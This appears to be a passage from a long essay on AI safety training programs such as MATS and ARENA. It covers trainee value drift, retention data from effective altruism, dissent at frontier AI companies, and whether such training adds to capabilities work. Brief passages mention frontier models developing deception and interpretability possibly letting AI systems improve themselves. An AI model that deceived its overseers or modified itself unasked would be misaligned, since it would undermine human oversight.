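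Pay makes it harder to leave. Companies often grant shares that employees receive in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. An engineer with a $400,000 grant spread evenly over four years would give up $250,000 by leaving after 18 months. Employees may also stay until they can sell shares they already own, and many of Anthropic's staff can't sell most of theirs until spring 2027. Owning shares may also make an employee less willing to support a regulation or a delay that would hurt the company's sales.

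Ties such as unvested shares can keep someone in a job without changing their values. An engineer may decide in March that the work is harmful but stay until November, when the next batch of shares vests. The larger danger is that they spend those eight months justifying the decision to stay.

Contracts mostly affect what people say. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of equity unless they signed agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. A former employee who said nothing before then may have been as worried as ever, so their silence is poor evidence of value drift. Ordinary confidentiality still applies, as it did when Anthropic's former head of safeguards research resigned.

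Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say publicly. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He still expected informal pressure and a lack of time to limit what he wrote. He already had a public reputation as a writer, and a new graduate probably could not negotiate the same terms.

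Losing touch with safety-minded friends may matter as much as anything the employer does. In *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members of the movement. Most reported no significant drift, but those who did often blamed a weaker connection to the community, competing values or burnout. According to a summary of the paper, people who volunteered for an interview were more involved than the average member, and so probably less likely to have drifted. The interviews can help identify possible causes of drift, but can't show how common each one is.

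People may also adjust their values to fit choices they have already made. Joey Savoie, a longtime member of the effective altruism movement, illustrated this with a fictional student based on several real people. The student runs an effective altruism group, lets it lapse during a hard year at university, and starts a relationship with someone who doesn't share the interest. The student then takes a consulting job, supposedly for career capital but also because the partner's family would approve of a more normal career. Each decision is reasonable, and the student never decides to stop caring. A trainee who joins a pretraining team "for two years" could change in much the same way, because it's easier to conclude that the work is harmless than to give up the job.

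### What retention studies found

Savoie made the best-known count in 2018. He looked back at 38 people he had met five years earlier, during his first year in the effective altruism movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by working for one of the movement's organizations or running a local group. He sorted them by how large a part effective altruism played in their lives, using donations of 50% and 10% of income as rough labels.

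After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the more dedicated 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still at their original level. The other 21 (55% of the 38) had become noticeably less involved, and many of those Savoie spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. But Savoie later estimated that about three quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved down to the 10% group, which would mean that only about 2 of the original 16 had dropped out entirely.

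Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours found much lower losses in 2020 when he looked up 69 people who had attended a weekend retreat in 2014. After six years, about 10 (14%) had dropped out, including only one of the 24 speakers but a fifth of everyone else. After reviewing several such samples, Todd guessed that 10% of highly engaged people with strong social ties would become less involved over five years. He guessed 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, 30% for enthusiasts without close ties, and 40% for people who had pledged donations but were otherwise not very involved.

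Those figures are not unusually high for a movement. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% with a five-year loss of 54% among highly involved members of Southern Baptist youth ministries. Among people who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, the loss was between 15% and 51%.

The EA Survey, a regular survey of the effective altruism movement, covers far more people in less depth. About 1,500 people took it in 2014. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014, which suggests that roughly 60% of the earlier group were still involved. Email addresses suggest a much lower figure, as only 15% of the 2015 respondents who gave an address used the same one in 2018. The 60% estimate is more believable because people change addresses, but it can also miss people who stayed in the movement and got tired of filling in the survey.

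*Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021) tracked people who used the services of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. Between 50% and 70% of those who took part in its projects in 2020 did so again in the part of 2021 the analysis covered. Among conference attendees who worked for effective altruism organizations, 95.3% were still involved.

Donation pledges provide the largest dataset. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but about 30% did five years later. Those who kept recording donations gave about as much as before, so the decline came from people who stopped giving, or at least stopped reporting.

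Some pledgers give without reporting it. Several readers of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* wrote that they had kept their pledge for years but recorded almost nothing. Giving What We Can surveyed people with no recorded donations for 2023, and 28 of the 48 who answered had donated. It then followed up with people who had ignored the survey, and all six who gave a figure had donated nothing to highly effective charities. Whitfield estimates that only about 40% of pledgers donated to such charities that year, because those who ignored the first survey were probably much less likely to have given.

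Any survey of former trainees could mislead in the same way. If Giving What We Can had relied on the first 48 answers, it would have concluded that most of the people with no recorded donations were still giving. People who lapse also seldom announce it. In 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can counted 1,450 new pledges and only 103 that ended.

The follow-up also shows how hard it is to tell value drift from a lost chance to act. Most respondents said they lacked income or planned to donate in future. They may have kept their values, but people who had abandoned the pledge for good were probably the least likely to reply.

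### How yearly losses add up

If the same share of people leaves every year, the share remaining after *n* years is (1 − annual loss)ⁿ. After five years, 77% remain if the annual loss is 5%, 59% if it is 10%, and 33% if it is 20%. The table uses this formula to compare studies that covered different periods.

| Group | Period | Result | Equivalent annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers at the 2014 retreat | 6 years | 23 of 24 still involved | 0.7% |
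| Everyone at the 2014 retreat | 6 years | About 59 of 69 still involved | 3% |
| Todd's estimate for the 2,000 most engaged | 5 years | 80% as involved as before | 4% |
| Staff of effective altruism organizations | About 1 year | 95.3% still involved | 5% |
| EA Survey respondents | 4 years | About 60% still responding | 12% |
| Giving What We Can pledgers | 5 years | Share recording donations fell by half | 13% |
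| Savoie's contacts | 5 years | 17 of 38 as involved as before | 15% |

People who pledge to donate drop out fastest at the start. In the curve Whitfield fitted to the pledge data, the share of people recording donations falls by about a quarter between the first year and the second, but by only 4% between the fifth and the sixth. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*, from Giving What We Can, later found that people stop even faster. If safety trainees follow a similar pattern, the first year or two in a new job matters most, and someone who is still committed after five years will probably stay committed.

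These figures apply imperfectly to safety trainees. Effective altruism covers several causes, so most of these studies would count someone who left AI safety to work on malaria as retained. A person might also let a donation pledge lapse but still accept a good safety job, because donating costs money and the job pays a salary. The samples are also old. Todd noted in 2020 that the movement had never been through a major scandal, but FTX collapsed two years later.

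Retention at frontier AI companies could be higher or lower than these averages. Employees there see the technology advance every day, which may keep the risks on their minds, and at some companies many colleagues share their concern. But acting on their values could cost them a fortune in shares, which was true of few people in these studies. Unplaced trainees are also at a disadvantage, because the best-retained groups worked in the movement or had friends there, and trainees who can't find a safety role often have neither a job nor friends in it.

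It seems reasonable to guess that, each year, 5% to 15% of unplaced trainees in ordinary industry jobs who still want to return to safety work will stop wanting to. After three years, between 61% and 86% would still want to return. The earlier example of a trainee who goes into industry first assumed a 60% chance of coming back. For that to hold, nearly all of those who still wanted a safety role would have to find one if they made up 61% of the group, and about 70% of them would have to if they made up 86%.

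### Staff who speak out or leave

Plenty of evidence suggests that commitment to safety can survive inside a frontier AI company. In 2021, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. After senior safety staff resigned in 2024, OpenAI dissolved its team for aligning superhuman AI. Other former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, found safety work elsewhere.

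More recent cases include people who stayed. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than its typical leader or employee, and less sure than he would like to be that the company was good for the world. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI.

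When Coxon resigned that September, two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

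If Marks is right, concern doesn't simply fade with time at a company. But senior staff may be more worried because they know more, or because many of them joined when the company was smaller and attracted people who were already worried. Comparing senior and junior employees can't separate these explanations. That would require asking the same people again after several years.

Nearly all the named dissenters are also a poor match for a trainee in a capabilities role. Hubinger, Marks and the departing OpenAI team worked on safety, so their jobs gave them daily reasons to think about the risks. Coxon is the closest match because he researched how to train models, but his resignation doesn't show whether he arrived with his concern or developed it at work. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he decided to leave the industry. His concern had survived, but so far he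 had left AI development without moving into a safety role.

Visible dissenters are a biased sample of the staff, because an engineer who quietly concludes that the risks are exaggerated doesn't get the audience that a public warning can. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

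The number of former trainees who resign publicly over safety doesn't show how many of those who stay in capabilities roles still care about it. Suppose 100 take such roles and five resign in public over safety within five years. Of the other 95, 80 might still be worried and be saving money, waiting for a transfer or raising objections in private, or 80 might not have thought about safety since their second year.

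Letters cover more people but have a similar problem. The 1,300 signatures come from several large companies, and people who were never in a training program could sign. Someone who refused may have feared for their job or disagreed with the proposal while sharing the concern. Signing is also a much smaller commitment than resigning or moving to a safety team, particularly when more than a thousand colleagues also sign.

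### Ways to protect commitment

Most of the suggested protections are sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them. The best evidence is on donation pledges, because Giving What We Can has records of what people did after pledging. These records show that unenforced promises are weak, since the share of people recording donations halves within five years. Giving What We Can's 2025 evaluation found much better retention among people who had tried a temporary pledge before committing to the full one. The trial may have helped them form a habit, or it may have discouraged people who would have lapsed anyway from taking the full pledge.

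Savoie recommends moving the money early. A donor who pays into a donor-advised fund can't take the money back to spend on a wedding or a house, and one who sets up an automatic monthly donation has to make an effort to stop. These methods protect the donations even if the donor's motivation fades. But they do nothing to bring the donor back to safety work. An engineer could give 10% every year while becoming more comfortable in a pretraining job.

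The retention studies best support keeping friends outside the company, since socially connected people stayed involved more often. This correlation may not be causal, because committed people also have more reason to keep such friends. 80,000 Hours advises employees not to let their social circle shrink to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. This can be hard in San Francisco, where a trainee's old friends from a fellowship may work at the same company or its main competitor. One suggestion is to ask friends to watch for signs that the employee is adopting the company's views too easily, and to step in if needed. A skeptic replied that a small community of nonprofits and individuals has little chance against the influence of some of the world's most valuable companies.

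A written exit condition states in advance what would make someone leave a job. Carlsmith published one, writing that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if Anthropic kept him from doing the amount and type of public writing he wanted. He also planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably afford to leave, even if Anthropic's shares lost value. An exit condition is of little use to someone who can't afford to act on it.

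Carlsmith's condition leaves a lot to his later judgment, because he decides how much writing is enough. A trainee could instead choose a condition that another person can check, such as "I will leave by June 2029 unless I have moved to a safety team." The trainee could still ignore it, but would have to explain why to whoever holds a copy.

Scheduled reviews are useful because jobs often change gradually. An engineer hired to test models for dangerous abilities might spend a little more time each quarter improving the next model, without deciding to change careers. At a yearly review, ideally with a friend who has no stake in the company, they could compare their current work with what they wrote when they joined. Since commitment seems to fade most early on, the first review should come within six months. Training programs could test the idea cheaply by offering a yearly call to a random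 half of their graduates and checking after two years whether that half had applied for more safety roles than the other half.

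## Whether safety training adds to the capabilities workforce

Many of the skills that safety programs teach are just as useful for building more powerful AI. Critics therefore worry that the programs lead some people into capabilities work who would otherwise have done something else. A graduate who would have joined a pretraining team anyway adds to this harm only to the extent that the training improved their work. About 5% to 10% of MATS alumni seem to work on capabilities, but nobody has measured how many of them would be doing so without MATS.

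Safety programs could speed up AI development even when their graduates don't take capabilities jobs. Graduates who stay in safety may do research that also makes AI products more useful, and people who came to AI through the safety community may found AI companies. Career data don't measure either effect, because an alignment researcher whose method improves a chatbot counts as a success, and a founder counts as one person no matter how many engineers they hire.

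### What a course adds to someone's skills

The 26 people who finished ARENA's June 2026 course rated their own skills before and after it. Their average confidence in building an agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6 out of 10. They estimated that learning the whole curriculum on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. If they are right, ARENA saves about a month for someone who would have learned the material anyway, and makes a larger difference to someone who would never have learned it otherwise. One participant thought the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work.

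ARENA tries to limit the risk by selecting applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue safety. It also advertises narrowly, through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list. During the course, participants' average confidence that technical safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. The rise is encouraging, but confidence at the end of a course is weak evidence of where people will work two years later.

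### MATS's defense

MATS argued in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023) that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

MATS also screened for motivation. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and in AI safety and effective altruism circles, required some knowledge of alignment, and paid much less than the median fellow could have earned in an industry internship. Finally, it estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left to solve.

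Trainees who would have worked in machine learning anyway could have had many different careers. For example, a physics student who would have spent ten years using machine learning to improve weather forecasts might instead join a pretraining team after a fellowship. Both jobs are in machine learning, but their effects on frontier AI are very different.

The defense is also in tension with MATS's claims about its benefits. If fellows arrive with the right degrees and a strong wish to work on safety, many would probably have found safety jobs without MATS. Careful screening therefore reduces both the harm a program can do and the credit it can take for its successes.

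MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. Its first four cohorts averaged about 39 alumni. If 6% to 10% of them now work on capabilities, each cohort produced an average of two to four capabilities researchers, although some would have done the same work without MATS.

### Does the screening still work?

Some of the barriers that MATS described in 2023 have weakened. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* compares the fourth program, in summer 2023, with the eighth, in summer 2025. Lermen took part in both. Fellows had to complete an online course in safety fundamentals before the fourth program but not before the eighth. Lermen says most people in the eighth were very concerned about existential risk from AI, but some seemed never to have thought about it. Oliver Habryka claims that half of the people finishing a MATS program couldn't really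 explain why AI might be an existential risk.

Lermen's impressions come from conversations, and Habryka's "half" is not based on a count. But both describe a plausible result of MATS's success. MATS was obscure in 2022, so few people would have applied without an interest in alignment. Now that it is well known, an ambitious student may want it on their résumé when applying to PhD programs or AI companies. Lermen suggests that MATS test applicants on basic alignment questions without internet access. He also suggests that it say plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put such students off.

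Low pay is another filter, but a poor one for people who see the MATS fellowship as a route to a much better-paid job at a frontier company. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd calls accepting a lower salary a "costly signal" of someone's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before the summer 2023 program, to make room for more fellows, and then to $30 after a survey found that 85% of alumni would accept that much. The $6,400 a month offered for winter 2027 comes to about $37 an hour for a 40-hour week. That is still well below what a frontier company pays, but fellows accept it for only three months.

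Readers of Lermen's post disagreed about how much motivation matters. One argued that people can build good tools for alignment research out of curiosity or pride in their work, without believing in existential risk. Another replied that building powerful AI would satisfy those motives more easily. The same reader called motivation the best way to steer an early-career program, because the program has no control over what graduates do next. The second reader's argument is stronger for unplaced trainees. A fellow who doesn't care much about the risks may do excellent safety research under a mentor, but has little reason to hold out for a safety role if a capabilities team makes an offer first.

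### When a program does net harm

A simple calculation shows how harmful capabilities work would have to be for a program to do more harm than good. Suppose S graduates work in safety and K in capabilities, and that fractions *a* and *b* of these groups, respectively, would not be in those fields without the program. The program has then added *a*S people to safety and *b*K to capabilities. It does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more than *a*S/(*b*K) times as much harm as one safety researcher does good.

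The table uses the 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among MATS alumni.

| Assumptions | Threshold for net harm |
|---|---|
| The program made the same difference to both groups (*a* = *b*) | 8 |
| *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 0.5 | 3.0 |
| *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 1 | 1.5 |
| *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 1, and the program brought everyone else in safety there a year earlier in a ten-year career | 2.2 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.19 comes from BlueDot's 2022 course, where 20 of the 105 people who moved into safety had shown no interest in such a career beforehand. The figure for MATS could be higher or lower. Setting *b* to 1 assumes the worst case, that nobody in the capabilities group would have been there without the program.

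The calculation also leaves out people whom a program diverts from capabilities into safety. Suppose 800 graduates work in safety and 100 in capabilities. With *a* = 0.19, the program brought 152 of the 800 into safety. If half of those 152 would otherwise have worked on capabilities, the program removed 76 people from that workforce and added 100, a net gain of 24. The threshold then rises from 1.5 to 6.3 (152 ÷ 24). If two thirds of the 152 would have worked on capabilities, the program would slightly shrink the capabilities workforce. Two thirds is probably too high, since many people who would have worked in machine learning would not have worked on frontier AI.

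MATS's 2023 estimate implies that a capabilities researcher does only 0.1 to 0.2 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, far below every threshold in the table. The commenter who supplied the 8:1 ratio under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, apparently a member of MATS's staff, was even more favorable, estimating that one new safety researcher would make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. They added that a figure of 10 "isn't crazy". They didn't explain the change from the 2023 estimate, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain this number is.

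Both estimates compare median researchers, but MATS graduates who work on capabilities are unlikely to be typical. Two of the three who described such jobs after the 2024 survey worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic. The next table assumes that such a graduate matters 20 times as much as the average researcher, as in the earlier example of 300 people doing the most important work.

| Estimate | Relative harm of a median capabilities researcher | Relative harm if the graduate matters 20 times as much |
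|---|---|---|
| One safety researcher offsets 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| One safety researcher offsets 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| One safety researcher offsets 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With MATS's 2023 figures, the relative harm is now 2 to 4. The program still does net good if it made the same difference to both groups, but it does net harm in the worst case. With the later figure of 100, it does net good in both cases. So the answer depends mostly on how many of the graduates in safety work would have gone into it anyway, and on how much more a frontier engineer matters than an ordinary one.

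A selective fellowship probably does more good than harm through its graduates' jobs. It would do net harm only if several pessimistic assumptions all held, and the worst case for *b* is hard to believe because frontier companies recruit from every good computer science department. The argument is weaker for a program that teaches the same technical skills but screens less carefully and places fewer people in safety. If its ratio were 2:1 instead of 8:1, every threshold in the first table would fall to a quarter of its value.

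### Safety research that improves products

Safety research can also speed up AI, so not everyone who works in safety should be counted as a pure benefit. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviors in toy environments and then applied it to language models. The result was InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

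ChatGPT's other ancestor was WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Its developers could present it as alignment work because a model that looks things up might be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined the project. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. The essay calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

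People disagree about how much of that would have happened anyway. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. The essay questions this, partly because raters strongly preferred InstructGPT. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS was "50-50" on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. He thought someone else would soon have had the same idea, and argued that the safety field was then too small to have done much with an extra year or two. By that reasoning, a delay would be worth considerably more now that the field has grown so much.

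Some safety research depends on capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes the view that certain dangers, such as deception, arise only in frontier models, so researchers can't study them in smaller ones. Kidd partly agrees. He thinks fellows can do excellent interpretability research on models well behind the frontier, but that experiments with AIs debating each other weren't possible until models were good enough at it. If so, faster AI progress helps some safety researchers but gives all of them less time.

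Safety research can also lead companies to take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* models a company that responds to better safety techniques by building or deploying something more powerful. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of disaster, and a new technique halves the danger of any given system. The company could keep its plans and face a 0.5% risk, or deploy a system that is twice as dangerous and stay at 1%. In some versions of the model, the company takes so much more risk that safety work lowers the chance of survival.

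Interpretability, a popular subject among fellows, could have a similar effect, though this is still speculative. Lermen warns that methods for understanding and editing a model's internals might let AI systems improve themselves. One reader argued that AI is good at simple, repetitive tasks, so a sufficiently interpretable model could examine millions of its own tiny circuits and adjust each one to perform better.

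Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, treat such effects as leakage and set a limit on how much capabilities knowledge a project can produce per unit of safety knowledge before it does net harm. The same idea applies to the calculation for training programs. If each safety researcher speeds up AI a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, eight of them add the equivalent of 0.8 capabilities researchers to the one already counted. This lowers the threshold in the most favorable case from 8 to 4.4 (8 ÷ 1.8).

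### Why a better ratio may not be enough

Another defense of training programs is that they can lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers across the field. A commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS added 500 graduates to each group, the ratio would fall to 7:1. The commenter considered this even split very pessimistic.

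The argument proves too much, because it would favor even a safety program that loses nine out of ten graduates to capabilities work. Suppose a program sends 900 graduates into capabilities and 100 into safety, leaving the field with 10,900 capabilities researchers and 1,100 safety researchers. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 9.9:1, which is a slight improvement by this standard.

The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is the right measure if all that matters is how much safety research is finished before powerful AI arrives. In a simple model where the pace of AI depends only on the number of capabilities researchers, 5% more of them makes powerful AI arrive about 5% sooner. A safety field that is 50% larger would still finish more research in the shorter time. But some safety work takes a fixed number of years, however many people do it.

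*A note about differential technological development* describes an imaginary alignment problem that takes 1,000 person-years to solve. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if doing so gets all 900 years of the divisible work done.

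The table combines this example with the growth from 10:1 to 7:1.

| | Before the program | After 500 people join each side |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Years until powerful AI | 26 | 24.8 |
| Person-years of safety work by then | 26,000 | 37,100 |
| Is the 25-year research finished? | Yes, with a year to spare | No, about three months short |

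The larger field does 43% more safety work but still fails, because it already had more people than it needed and too little time. The ratio argument therefore doesn't hold if the outcome depends on the absolute speed of AI development.

The example depends on how much each extra capabilities researcher speeds up AI. Companies also need chips, and AI agents do a growing share of the research, so 5% more people may speed up progress by much less than 5%. If the 500 extra researchers made progress only 1% faster, powerful AI would arrive after 25.7 years, and the research that takes 25 years would finish in time.

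It also matters whether alignment needs decades of slow theory. Readers of the note pointed out that large teams can speed up engineering a great deal, as countries do in wartime. If AI improves gradually, practical methods that work well enough for one generation of models might also help researchers develop methods for the next. The note's reply to the engineering comparison is that nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful AI even in principle, so there is no well-defined project for thousands of engineers to join.

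If powerful AI is three years away, a 5% speedup would bring it forward by less than two months, and nobody would finish theoretical work that takes 25 years either way. But hiring more people can't speed up some shorter work either. Illinois's independent audits of AI developers, for example, don't begin until 2028. Two months could matter for a law or an international agreement that is nearly ready, but would make no difference to one that nobody has drafted.

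### Companies with roots in the safety community

Averages can also hide rare events with very large effects. Another commenter on the same essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to build a community concerned about existential risk. The commenter thought that, if those companies are counted, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

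Several AI companies have connections to AI safety work, some stronger than others. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference run by an organization that worked on AI risk. Concern about the dangers of AI helped motivate some of OpenAI's founders in 2015. Anthropic has the closest connection, since its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. In 2025, former Epoch AI staff started Mechanize, the training-environment company.

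*What just happened?* adds that researchers at the leading companies often justified speeding up AI by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. In many cases, that someone else was another researcher from the same community using the same excuse. Each might have been right that someone else would do it, but together they could have slowed down.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all older than MATS, and Mechanize's founders came from a research organization, so none of this is direct evidence against programs such as MATS or ARENA. But one such founder among a program's graduates could outweigh everyone else. Suppose one graduate in 10,000 starts a company that speeds up AI as much as 10,000 capabilities researchers would, which averages out to one extra capabilities researcher per graduate. A program with 800 graduates in safety and 100 in capabilities would then have the effect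 of 1,000 capabilities researchers instead of 100, and every threshold in the first table would fall to a tenth of its value. The worst-case threshold would be 0.15, within the range of harm that MATS's own 2023 estimate implies. Yet at that rate, a survey of 500 alumni would have only about a 5% chance of including such a founder.

The numbers are invented, and 10,000 is too high if the new company mainly hires engineers away from its rivals. The calculation should also include rare successes. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and a single organization that caught a dangerous model in time could be worth more than a thousand ordinary research careers. The essay's author accepts that building up the field can also empower people who do great damage, citing FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, but still believes the work has been very positive overall.

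Habryka replies that anyone who blames the community for the companies must also credit it for the concern about catastrophic risk. The community worked on the problem for years before most people took it seriously, and it is now one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. Habryka thinks this may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but he also finds it quite plausible that the overall effect has been negative. Another commenter doubts that a world with slower AI progress would have used the extra time well, since fewer people would have seen the danger coming.

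The reply is fair as a judgment of the past, but it doesn't justify the next program. Concern about catastrophic risk already exists, so training another hundred engineers won't create it. New programs probably also do less harm than earlier ones, because companies are committing trillions of dollars to AI and few investors or students still need the safety community to tell them that AI matters.

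Habryka also thinks programs differ too much to judge as a group. His rough test is whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than to places that reward helping others understand the situation accurately. By that test, a fellowship whose graduates mostly join frontier companies' safety teams is harder to defend than one that trains evaluators for governments, even if both place 80% of their alumni in safety.
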